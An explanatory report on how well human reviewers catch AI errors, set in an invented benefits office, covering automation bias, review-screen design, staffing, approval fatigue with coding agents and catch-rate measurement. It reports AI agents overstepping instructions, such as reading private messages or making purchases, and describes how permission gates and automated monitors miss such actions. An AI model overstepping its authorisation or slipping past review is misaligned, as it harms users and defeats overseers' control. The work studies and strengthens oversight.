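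An explanation of an AI output can mislead a reviewer because every fact in it may be true even when the conclusion is wrong. It may, for example, cite a patient's actual history to support a mistaken conclusion. A draft refusal that cites a claimant's real payslip, with the correct employer and amount, looks well supported even if the payslip is for the wrong month.

Another type of explanation gave the prescribing rule, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw a rule averaged 0.327. This hints that a rule is easier to check than a list of features, but the differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant. Even clinicians who saw a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes, averaged 0.311.

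Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity. But greater familiarity was also associated with lower accuracy and higher confidence. Training that only tells reviewers to distrust AI could therefore lead them to reject more outputs without getting better at choosing which to reject.

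McCradden (2021) agreed in a published reply, *When is accuracy off-target?*, that explainability may fall short of its ethical ideal. She considers it vital that clinicians can recognise and reject wrong predictions, since even the best systems will make some. Explanations may still be useful for other purposes, such as telling a claimant why the office refused a claim or helping engineers find a fault. But a well-written reason does not give reviewers the means they need to test it.

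Language models may make errors harder to spot because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that their confident wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about more recent research, reports that doctors deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanation when they saw it before forming their own view. This raises the question of whether the reviewer should see the recommendation only after forming a view.

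### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 members of the public. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, then choose a replacement with less. A simulated AI advised them and gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals.

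Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
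| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people gave more than three times as many correct answers with forcing, but people who had no AI still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is better evidence for slowing people down than for asking for their own view first.

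Forcing also seems to have made participants less accurate when the AI was right. An improvement of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the meals should have raised the overall result by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. Participants therefore probably did about 5 points worse on the other meals, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

This matters more in an office where most drafts are correct. Suppose the same gain and loss applied to the invented office's refusals and cuts, of which 5 per cent are wrong. If releasing a wrong draft costs £2,000 and wrongly changing a correct one costs £500, as before, forcing would save 0.05 × 0.19 × £2,000 = £19 per draft and cost 0.95 × 0.05 × £500 = about £24. Choosing ingredients is too different from deciding claims for these amounts to be good estimates, but they show that an office should measure how a forcing design affects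 correct drafts as well as wrong ones.

A more recent trial casts doubt on the benefit itself. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants, whom they call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents still practising under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

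The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, then made it less accurate in stages. Its accuracy was 90 per cent for the first ten sounds, 60 per cent for the next ten, then 50 per cent, and finally zero. For the last ten they also showed a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent.

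The people who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so their listening had not become worse. But in the last block every recommendation was wrong, so anyone who switched to agree with the AI gave up a correct answer. The group's confidence in its initial answers had fallen sooner than its trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the system.

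Few realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. An office therefore cannot rely on its reviewers to report that the software has got worse, and needs a suspension rule like the one in the previous section.

The trial was small, with 24 people in each group, and the AI always declined in the same order. Participants could not examine a patient or consult further records. Across all four blocks the two groups did about equally well, so the result is not good evidence that judging first does harm, but it does show that judging first doesn't always help.

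The two experiments may have had different results because participants had different evidence available. A participant in the food experiment could look at the plate again and see the ingredient the AI had missed. A heart murmur can be faint, and someone who thinks they heard one has little evidence to cite when a supposedly 96 per cent accurate system gives a different answer. If this conjecture is right, judging first should help a benefits reviewer more when checking a payslip than when deciding, for example, whether an illness prevents someone from working.

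The heart-sound trial also suggests a change to the design, because its participants could abandon their first answer without giving a reason. The invented office could save the reviewer's first finding before the draft opens, and let the reviewer change it only by citing a document or rule they had overlooked. If the reviewer and the draft still disagree, and neither the file nor the rules settle it, the case would go to another reviewer who has not seen the draft. Nobody appears to have tested this version, and it would take time, which the next section considers.

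### What the reviewer's screen should hold

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had information from outside the system they were checking, which participants in most of the other experiments lacked. The invented office should build its review screen around such information and show the AI's draft last.

| On the screen, in order | Where it comes from | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's request and own account | The application, letters and notes of calls, in the claimant's words | The draft ignores an explanation the claimant has already given |
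| The original documents | Scans, with the name, date of birth and period covered beside the claimant's details | The payslip belongs to a stranger or to another month |
| The rule | The current official text, with a calculation the reviewer can redo | The draft uses an old rate or an average where the law requires actual earnings |
| What is missing | A fixed checklist for this type of decision | The office never received a document, or filed it elsewhere |
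| A fact from outside the system | A call to the claimant or employer, or a record that the AI system does not use | The data feeding the system is wrong |
| The draft decision | The AI system | The draft's result or reasons differ from the reviewer's finding |

The original documents have to be one click away. A summary written by the same AI system can't replace them, because anything the system missed or misread will also be missing or wrong in the summary. If files are too long to read in full, the screen can link to the relevant page, but it should also list the documents the draft doesn't cite. The mammogram pilot suggests that people pay less attention where the software has found nothing, so reviewers most need encouragement to check the uncited documents.

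The screen should list each condition of the rule and what the office has to establish. For example, if the benefit depends on earnings in June, the screen could have an empty field for the June figure, which the reviewer fills in from a payslip. Unlike ticking a box labelled "I have checked the earnings", copying the figure is a small form of cognitive forcing and produces a result that someone else can check.

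Fixed rules should produce the list of missing evidence, because a system with no record of a document cannot report that it is missing. In an invented case, a draft decision would end a woman's carer's payment because she has sent no proof of the hours she spends looking after her father. The draft is well written, and everything in it agrees with the file. But the checklist shows that on 3 June the office asked for a letter from the hospital and has recorded no reply. The reviewer searches the incoming post under the father's name and finds the letter, which someone had added to his file.

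The outside fact must come from an independent source. Two screens that draw on the same database are one source, even if different departments own them. If the tax office has attached a stranger's earnings to a claimant's record, a reviewer who checks that record will see the same wrong earnings. For a refusal or cut, at least one important fact should therefore come from the claimant, or from a person or document that the claimant can identify. Australia's compliance officers worked in much this way before Robodebt.

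It is less clear whether to show the AI's confidence. Thomas Dratsch, who led the 2023 mammogram study, suggests showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But in the food experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than those who saw only its explanation. Many language models also give high confidence scores to wrong answers. The invented office would do better to use confidence scores to choose which awards to hold, without showing the scores to the reviewer, because a figure of 98 per cent would discourage a second look.

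Too many warnings also cause problems. In the mammogram pilot, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. If every benefit file showed six warnings, reviewers would soon stop reading them. A warning should name a specific conflict, such as "Date of birth on payslip differs from claim", and link to the two documents.

Training should give reviewers practice with real mistakes. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and an office that trains new staff on ten correct drafts would build the same misplaced trust. New reviewers could instead start with a mix of correct drafts and ones that colleagues rejected, and explain how they told the two apart. They could also spend some weeks deciding claims without a draft, since the Allegheny staff had learned to decide unaided before their tool arrived.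 Later, the office should tell them the result of any appeal against a decision they released.

No experiment described here tested a complete screen of this kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues call for controlled studies of each element because their data could not separate the effects of each. An office should treat the layout as a reasonable first design and compare it with alternatives before relying on it.

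### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks better screens don't address the larger problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is what a reviewer at a release gate provides.

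He argues, first, that these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's errors, but most of the research suggests that they "cannot reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions". Second, because lawmakers and the public believe in the safeguard, governments can adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to justify or abandon. The human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails, while the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. On this view, a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because people stop asking whether the system should exist.

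Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it must explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for this kind of decision, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency must then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or does not suit the task, the agency may not use it, even with a reviewer.

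A simple calculation supports his concern about flawed systems. A reviewer can reduce the harm that poor software does, but cannot make it as safe as good software. If the invented office's reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, about 2.4 wrong refusals and cuts go out each day. If the office bought worse software, with 20 per cent of drafts wrong, and justified the purchase by pointing to the reviewer, 24 of the 120 drafts would be wrong and almost ten of those would go out. The original software would send out only six with no reviewer.

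Robodebt supports his view too, because reviewing individual debts could not have made its rule lawful. If the department had been required to publish its legal and statistical case for income averaging, lawyers and welfare groups could have challenged the scheme before the first notice went out. The officials who hid the scheme's legal problems might have written a misleading justification, but misleading the public would have been harder than keeping the legal advice private.

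The Allegheny study is the best reply to Green's first step, because trained staff using a real system did correct many wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should strengthen people's ability to find mistakes, and they warn against fully automating the task. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, also argued that human oversight can work and called for the Act to require tests of it. Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. He would demand that evidence before an agency adopts the system, and would let the public refuse.

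His alternative also leaves gaps. Advance approval covers the system as a whole, so it cannot catch an individual error, such as a stranger's payslip in one claimant's file. It also might not have prevented the Allegheny fault, which arose when a working tool received bad data. A written justification can become a formality just as a review can, particularly if the public body that approves it lacks the time or expertise to question it. Waiting for approval can also do harm if the new system would have made fewer mistakes than the staff it assists. The proposal is for governments, so it would not have applied to Cigna or Uber.

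The experiments since 2021 mostly strengthen Green's first step. In the mammogram pilot, readers found fewer cancers when the tool had missed them than when they worked alone, although its false alarms did no such harm. In the heart-sound trial, people's accuracy fell below their unaided level as the AI got worse. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, reaches a similar conclusion about institutions and calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias. These results do not show that review is useless, since people rejected at least some wrong outputs in every study that measured this. They seem to have done best where they could consult other evidence.

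The second step is harder to test because it concerns what governments would have done without a human reviewer to point to, which none of the experiments measured. Cigna's reported practice fits the argument, since the company relied on its doctors' signatures to defend its system. But the department behind Robodebt went ahead with its system while removing staff from the process, so an organisation may adopt a bad system without a reviewer to make it look safe.

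An office can follow Green's order even if no law requires it. Before connecting its software to any live claim, the invented office should publish the software's measured error rate, the legal basis for each rule, and the error rate the office would accept without a reviewer. If the software fails that standard, the office should not use it, however good the review screen is.

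## How many cases and agent actions a reviewer can judge

The review screen in the invented benefits office protects claimants only if reviewers have time to use it. Suppose a careful review takes 15 minutes: three for the claimant's own account, four for the original documents, three to redo the calculation, two for the checklist of missing evidence, and three to read the draft and write the record. Reviewing the day's 120 refusals and cuts would then take 30 hours. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task, but it doesn't set a number, so the office has to work out its own.

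### The staffing sum

After breaks, meetings and training, a reviewer may have six productive hours a day. Five reviewers could therefore do the 30 hours, but only if all five came in every day and always had a case to review. If the office plans for reviewers to spend 80 per cent of their productive hours on cases, it gets 4.8 hours from each person and needs seven people (30 ÷ 4.8 = 6.25, rounded up).

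Besides reviewing refusals and cuts, the office planned to hold about 28 awards a day as a random sample and to have a colleague reread 12 files. If the law did not let the office automate awards, reviewers would have to read all 400 drafts.

| Daily work in the invented office | Hours at 15 minutes each | Reviewers at 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| 120 refusals and cuts | 30 | 7 |
| The same, plus 28 awards and 12 second readings | 40 | 9 |
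| All 400 drafts | 100 | 21 |
| 500 refusals and cuts, if the office grew | 125 | 27 |

Suppose the office has only three reviewers for its 120 refusals and cuts. They have 18 hours between them, or nine minutes a case. They will probably skip the steps that leave no record, such as searching the incoming post for a missing letter. If the office takes on another benefit and the number of cases rises to 500, each gets about two minutes, which is enough to read the draft but not the evidence.

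The reviewers in this example drift away from checking without anyone telling them to. The queue still empties every evening, and the monthly report shows four times as many completed reviews. In Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG warns of the same drift when a team that reviewed 50 decisions a day faces 500.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems that differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. On 400 drafts a day, that gap would be about 38 extra reviews, or two more reviewers. An office choosing between suppliers should therefore ask how much review each system needs, as well as how often it is right.

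### Why a team needs slack

If each of five reviewers is away one day in ten, the team averages 27 hours of review a day but needs 30. The backlog grows by 12 cases a day and reaches 240 after four weeks. The team has no spare hours to clear it, so it can catch up only by reading faster.

Uneven arrivals have a similar effect. A reviewer with nothing to do on a quiet morning cannot save that hour for a busy afternoon. When people are nearly always busy, there are few quiet spells to absorb a rush, and one rush runs into the next. For a single person whose cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, the standard formula is

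average wait = average handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the day that the person is busy. In the invented office, this fits the benefit rules lead, who answers escalated questions alone. Suppose each question takes an hour on average.

| Share of the day the rules lead is busy | Average wait before the lead starts on a question |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
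| 95% | 19 hours |

Raising the workload from 80 to 95 per cent of capacity adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. At six productive hours a day, a 19-hour wait is more than three working days, so the average question would miss the two-day deadline on the escalation ladder.

A team that shares one list does much better, because whoever is free takes the next case. On the same assumptions, a draft would wait about two minutes with seven reviewers and nine minutes with six. With five, the queue would tend to grow without limit. The office needs the spare time that a team of seven has in order to meet its deadlines and still give each draft 15 minutes, though managers often see spare time as waste.

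### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers with enough time may still miss errors because they rarely see one. Psychologists use the term *prevalence effect* for people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Researchers have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and harmless ones. One group spent most of the experiment on sets of 80 images, having been told that 10 per cent were blasts, and missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts. Another group, whose images were 90 per cent blasts, called more than half of the harmless cells blasts. Both groups looked at the same number of images, so tiredness is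 unlikely to be the main cause. People seem to shift their answers towards what they expect to see.

When the researchers combined seven judgments on each image by majority vote, the group missed more blasts than a typical individual did. If three people each independently catch 48.9 per cent of errors, a majority vote catches only 48.4 per cent. An office would do better to let any one reviewer hold a draft, though it would then also hold more correct drafts.

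The students were not professionals and judged cells without an AI recommendation, so the 51 per cent figure does not apply to benefit decisions. But wrong drafts in the invented office are rarer than the blasts were, at 5 per cent, and a better system would make them rarer still.

Suppose the office's supplier reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent because they rarely find anything. The office would send out about 210 wrong refusals and cuts a year, compared with 600 before, so claimants would still be much better off. But a manager who assumed that reviewers still caught 60 per cent would expect only 120. The reviewers would still work a total of 30 hours a day, and would now stop about one wrong draft every three days.

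Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy with 290 people on a medical image-labelling app. Blasts made up a fifth of the images people had to label. The app mixed in other images with known answers and, after each of these, showed people whether they had been right. When blasts also made up a fifth of these feedback images, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts in the rest. When blasts made up half of the feedback images, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The invented office could try a short daily practice set in which half the drafts are wrong and reviewers learn the answer immediately, while watching for a rise in wrong changes to correct drafts.

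### Approval requests from AI agents

A person reviewing an AI agent's work may have to judge every step of a task instead of one finished draft. An agent might ask permission to open a file, change a record or send a message, and one person may answer hundreds of these requests a day. *Approval fatigue* means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests. The rate was 97 per cent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so one can conclude little from the acceptance rate alone.

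An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent refused when it came after 50 or more other requests.

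Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with automated screening. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own systems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups of people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, a catch rate of 17 per cent at the start of a session is very low.

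Some people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave users too little information, such as the name of a routine-looking script but not what it would do.

Frequent requests also lead people to remove the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can come from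 habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so users who let the agent run without approval may not be doing so because they trust it.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They seem to be moving from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring works better for edits that are easy to undo than for letters to claimants.

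### Four ways to ask less often

Suppose a caseworker in the invented office has an agent that gathers evidence for 20 claims a day. For each claim, the agent looks up 12 records, changes two and sends one message, so it takes 300 actions a day.

| What the caseworker approves | Requests a day | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 300 | Anything, once the caseworker stops reading |
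| Record changes and messages only | 60 | The agent reads a stranger's file and relies on it |
| One plan for each claim | 20 | The plan is sound, but the agent enters the wrong amount |
| One group of proposed changes for each claim | 20 | An early mistake has shaped everything after it |
| Only what automated screening refers to a person | Probably a few | The agent follows its instructions but has the wrong facts |

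A reviewer who is asked only about irreversible or outward-facing actions does not check the small steps that lead to them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, while generally requiring a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact ones. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, lets the agent write code without asking for approval but reads each code review it drafts for another team.

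Sorting the actions can also introduce errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. When a simulated user banned a whole category, 14 per cent of the tools that belonged in it still got through because the model had mislabelled them.

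Asking people less often does not necessarily make them more careful either. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked about every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. A second group was asked about only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven unwanted ones, and blocked 53.9 per cent of the unwanted ones.

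A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40 per cent of unwanted actions. They could have banned whole categories, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The study was small, and Yan recruited some extra participants only for this group. Some participants may also have welcomed an action that Yan counted as overreach, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

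*Approving a plan* means the reviewer doesn't see the details of how the agent carries it out. A caseworker might approve "ask the employer about June wages" and never see that the agent has picked the wrong employer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about errors in the details of an action. But people seem to read plans. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, although part of the difference may be that plans need correcting more often.

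When requests are grouped, the reviewer can't stop an early mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. When they saw errors only at the end, they did not know which step to examine. People can also check finished work too generally. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran standard checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A group should therefore be short and cover one claim, since signing off on a long group with one click would repeat Cigna's batch signing.

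With *automated screening*, no person judges what the screening model lets through. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks any actions that seem dangerous or unauthorised. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, including 137 of the 143 that people had refused.

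It did less well on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

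This screening checks whether an action is authorised, not whether it is correct. If the invented office has told its agent to update earnings from payslips, the agent could enter a stranger's earnings and the action would still look authorised. Screening can relieve caseworkers of routine requests, but it cannot replace a reviewer before a refusal or cut takes effect.

### Does overseeing an agent wear away the skill it needs?

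Approval fatigue may pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that some of the damage lasts longer.

One argument for human supervision is that nobody can test an agent in advance for everything it might do, so a person has to supervise it while it runs. That person must know the task well, keep track of what the agent is doing and be willing to doubt it. But someone who hands a task to an agent practises the task less, follows the work less closely and gets used to agreeing with the agent. The cases that still need a person are also the rare and difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an *irony of automation* in 1983.

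Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next review worse.

Their best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Endoscopists found precancerous lesions at a rate of 28.4 per cent before they began routinely using AI in colonoscopies, and 22.4 per cent when they later worked without it. Communications of the ACM gives a similar account. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. It also measured how well doctors found lesions on their own, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes.

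Evidence about agents is more direct but less exact. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which Passi also co-wrote, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they do not show that the developers were once better at checking. Mitchell and colleagues also cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about reviewing.

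Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Its evidence for lasting harm to reviewers comes mostly from other tasks and from people's accounts of their own attention, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. A stronger test would follow the same reviewers for a year and measure whether they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, which is a fair point because a reviewer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next. But the experienced users who interrupt their agents more often have evidently adapted to some extent.

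The proposed remedies are worth trying even if the harm proves smaller than feared. They include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regularly doing the work without AI. Another proposal is to track reviewers' speed and disagreement rates, with the warning that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

If each of the seven reviewers in the invented office decided one claim a day without a draft, at 30 minutes a claim, the team would spend 3.5 hours a day on this, which a team with no slack could not spare. New staff have fewer other chances to learn because, as the KPMG partner notes, organisations often start by automating the junior work that gives people the experience to review.

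### When there are more cases than time

The office can stop reviews from shrinking towards two minutes by setting a fixed time for each review and letting the number of cases vary. With three reviewers working at 80 per cent of capacity, it can give 15 minutes to 57 drafts a day. The other 63 refusals and cuts stay on hold, and people who already receive a payment keep it under the expiry defaults. By Friday 315 drafts are waiting, and the head of decisions has to choose what to do about them.

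The office could make fewer automated decisions. This works well for optional decisions, such as checking old claims for overpayments, which Australia limited to the most likely cases before Robodebt. But the office has to answer the claims people make, and deciding the 63 cases by hand would take 31.5 hours a day, twice as long as reviewing drafts.

More reviewers would cost less than that. If a reviewer costs £170 a day, going from three to seven adds £680 a day. With six wrong drafts a day, and a combined loss to claimants and the office of £2,000 from each one released, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves £120 a day. The four new reviewers would therefore cover their cost if they raised the catch rate by about six points, provided they did not also change more correct drafts.

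The office could instead admit that its decisions are automated. It would have to stop telling claimants that an official had considered their case, and provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions, including review by a person for anyone who asks. The three reviewers could then review 28 requests a day at half an hour each, which would be enough if fewer than about a quarter of the 120 people asked. Those who asked would get a better review than is possible in nine minutes, but no one would review the other cases.

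The law may rule out automating these decisions. It would in the EU unless an exception to Article 22 applies, and it usually would in the UK for decisions that rely on health data. An office that can neither automate lawfully nor hire more reviewers has to cut back optional checks and decide the remaining claims as fast as its staff can manage, even if claimants wait longer.

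## Testing whether the gate works

An office that gives its reviewers 15 minutes a case still doesn't know how many wrong decisions they stop. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or refuse. It proves little on its own, because a low rate can come from good software or from inattentive reviewers. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have corrected every mistake if 5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, but if 20 per cent were wrong, they accepted at least three-quarters of the mistakes.

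Banks have the same difficulty with credit ratings, which a statistical model proposes and an expert may override. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, suggests comparing the override rate with the share of ratings the model is expected to get wrong. An override rate above that share means either that experts are changing correct ratings or that the model is worse than the bank thought. Experts who override less often are either missing errors or working with a better model than the bank thought. Tasche treats a high rate as the clearer warning because both explanations for it point to a problem. In a benefits office, where automation bias leads reviewers to accept what the software drafts, a low rate deserves at least as much suspicion.

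An override rate of zero is easier to interpret. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Each of the seven reviewers in the invented benefits office sees about 17 wrong drafts a month, so a month without a single change can't be luck.

### When a gate adds errors

Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes or refuses. Then

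override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e × c is the share of all drafts that reviewers put right, and (1 − e) × f is the share that they spoil. The gate reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

In the hypothetical office, six of the day's 120 refusals and cuts are wrong and the other 114 are correct. The table shows how different reviewers would handle them.

| Reviewer in the invented office | Catch rate | False-override rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions left each day |
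|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 4.9% | 4.7 |
| Distracted | 35% | 2% | 3.7% | 6.2 |
| Quick to object | 75% | 6% | 9.5% | 8.3 |
| Changes drafts at random | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 11.3 |

The careful reviewer corrects 3.6 drafts a day and spoils 2.3. The distracted one also spoils 2.3 but corrects only 2.1, which leaves slightly more wrong decisions than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. A reviewer must catch 38 per cent of the wrong drafts (0.95 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05) to make up for the ones they spoil. Yet the two reviewers' override rates differ by only about one and a half drafts a day, which a manager could easily attribute to chance or better software. Someone who changed drafts at random could match the careful reviewer's override rate while nearly doubling the number of errors.

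A reviewer who is quick to object finds the most errors but can still do harm. If reviewers spoil more than 5.3 per cent of the correct drafts, they ruin more drafts than the software got wrong, so the gate does harm even if they catch every error.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell good drafts from bad ones and how readily they object. A manager who tells reviewers to reject more drafts changes only how readily they object, which raises both the share of bad drafts they catch (c) and the share of good drafts they reject (f). Showing reviewers better evidence on the screen can raise c without raising f.

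Real reviewers can have a high false-override rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings. At those rates, the invented office would end the day with almost 15 wrong decisions instead of six. Such reviewers would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 18.5 per cent of drafts were wrong. The comparison is rough because the experiment counted stated disagreements, and a reviewer may have doubts about a draft without changing it.

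A count of errors also gives each one the same weight. On the figures used earlier, releasing a wrong refusal or cut costs £2,000, and wrongly changing a correct one costs £500. The distracted reviewer prevents £4,200 of loss a day and causes £1,140. Even after £1,200 for the reviews, the gate is worth having, although more decisions end up wrong with it than without it. An office should report both results, because the claimants who lose a payment are different from those who later have to repay one.

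These results change when the software does. If only 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, the catch rate fell to 30 per cent and the false-override rate, f, stayed at 2 per cent, the gate would prevent £720 of loss a day but cause almost £1,200, before the cost of review. The false-override rate might fall too, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises research showing that people raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. An office can't assume this, so it should measure the catch and false-override rates again after any major update.

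### Seeded errors and how many to use

A *seeded error* is a wrong output that the office places in the queue to test whether reviewers find it. The office knows the right answer, so it can measure the catch rate directly. It should record what happened to the output, because a reviewer who writes "looks odd" and then releases it has not caught the error.

Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 80 per cent, but 50 cases is a small sample. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the share found, n the number of seeds, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are

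(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

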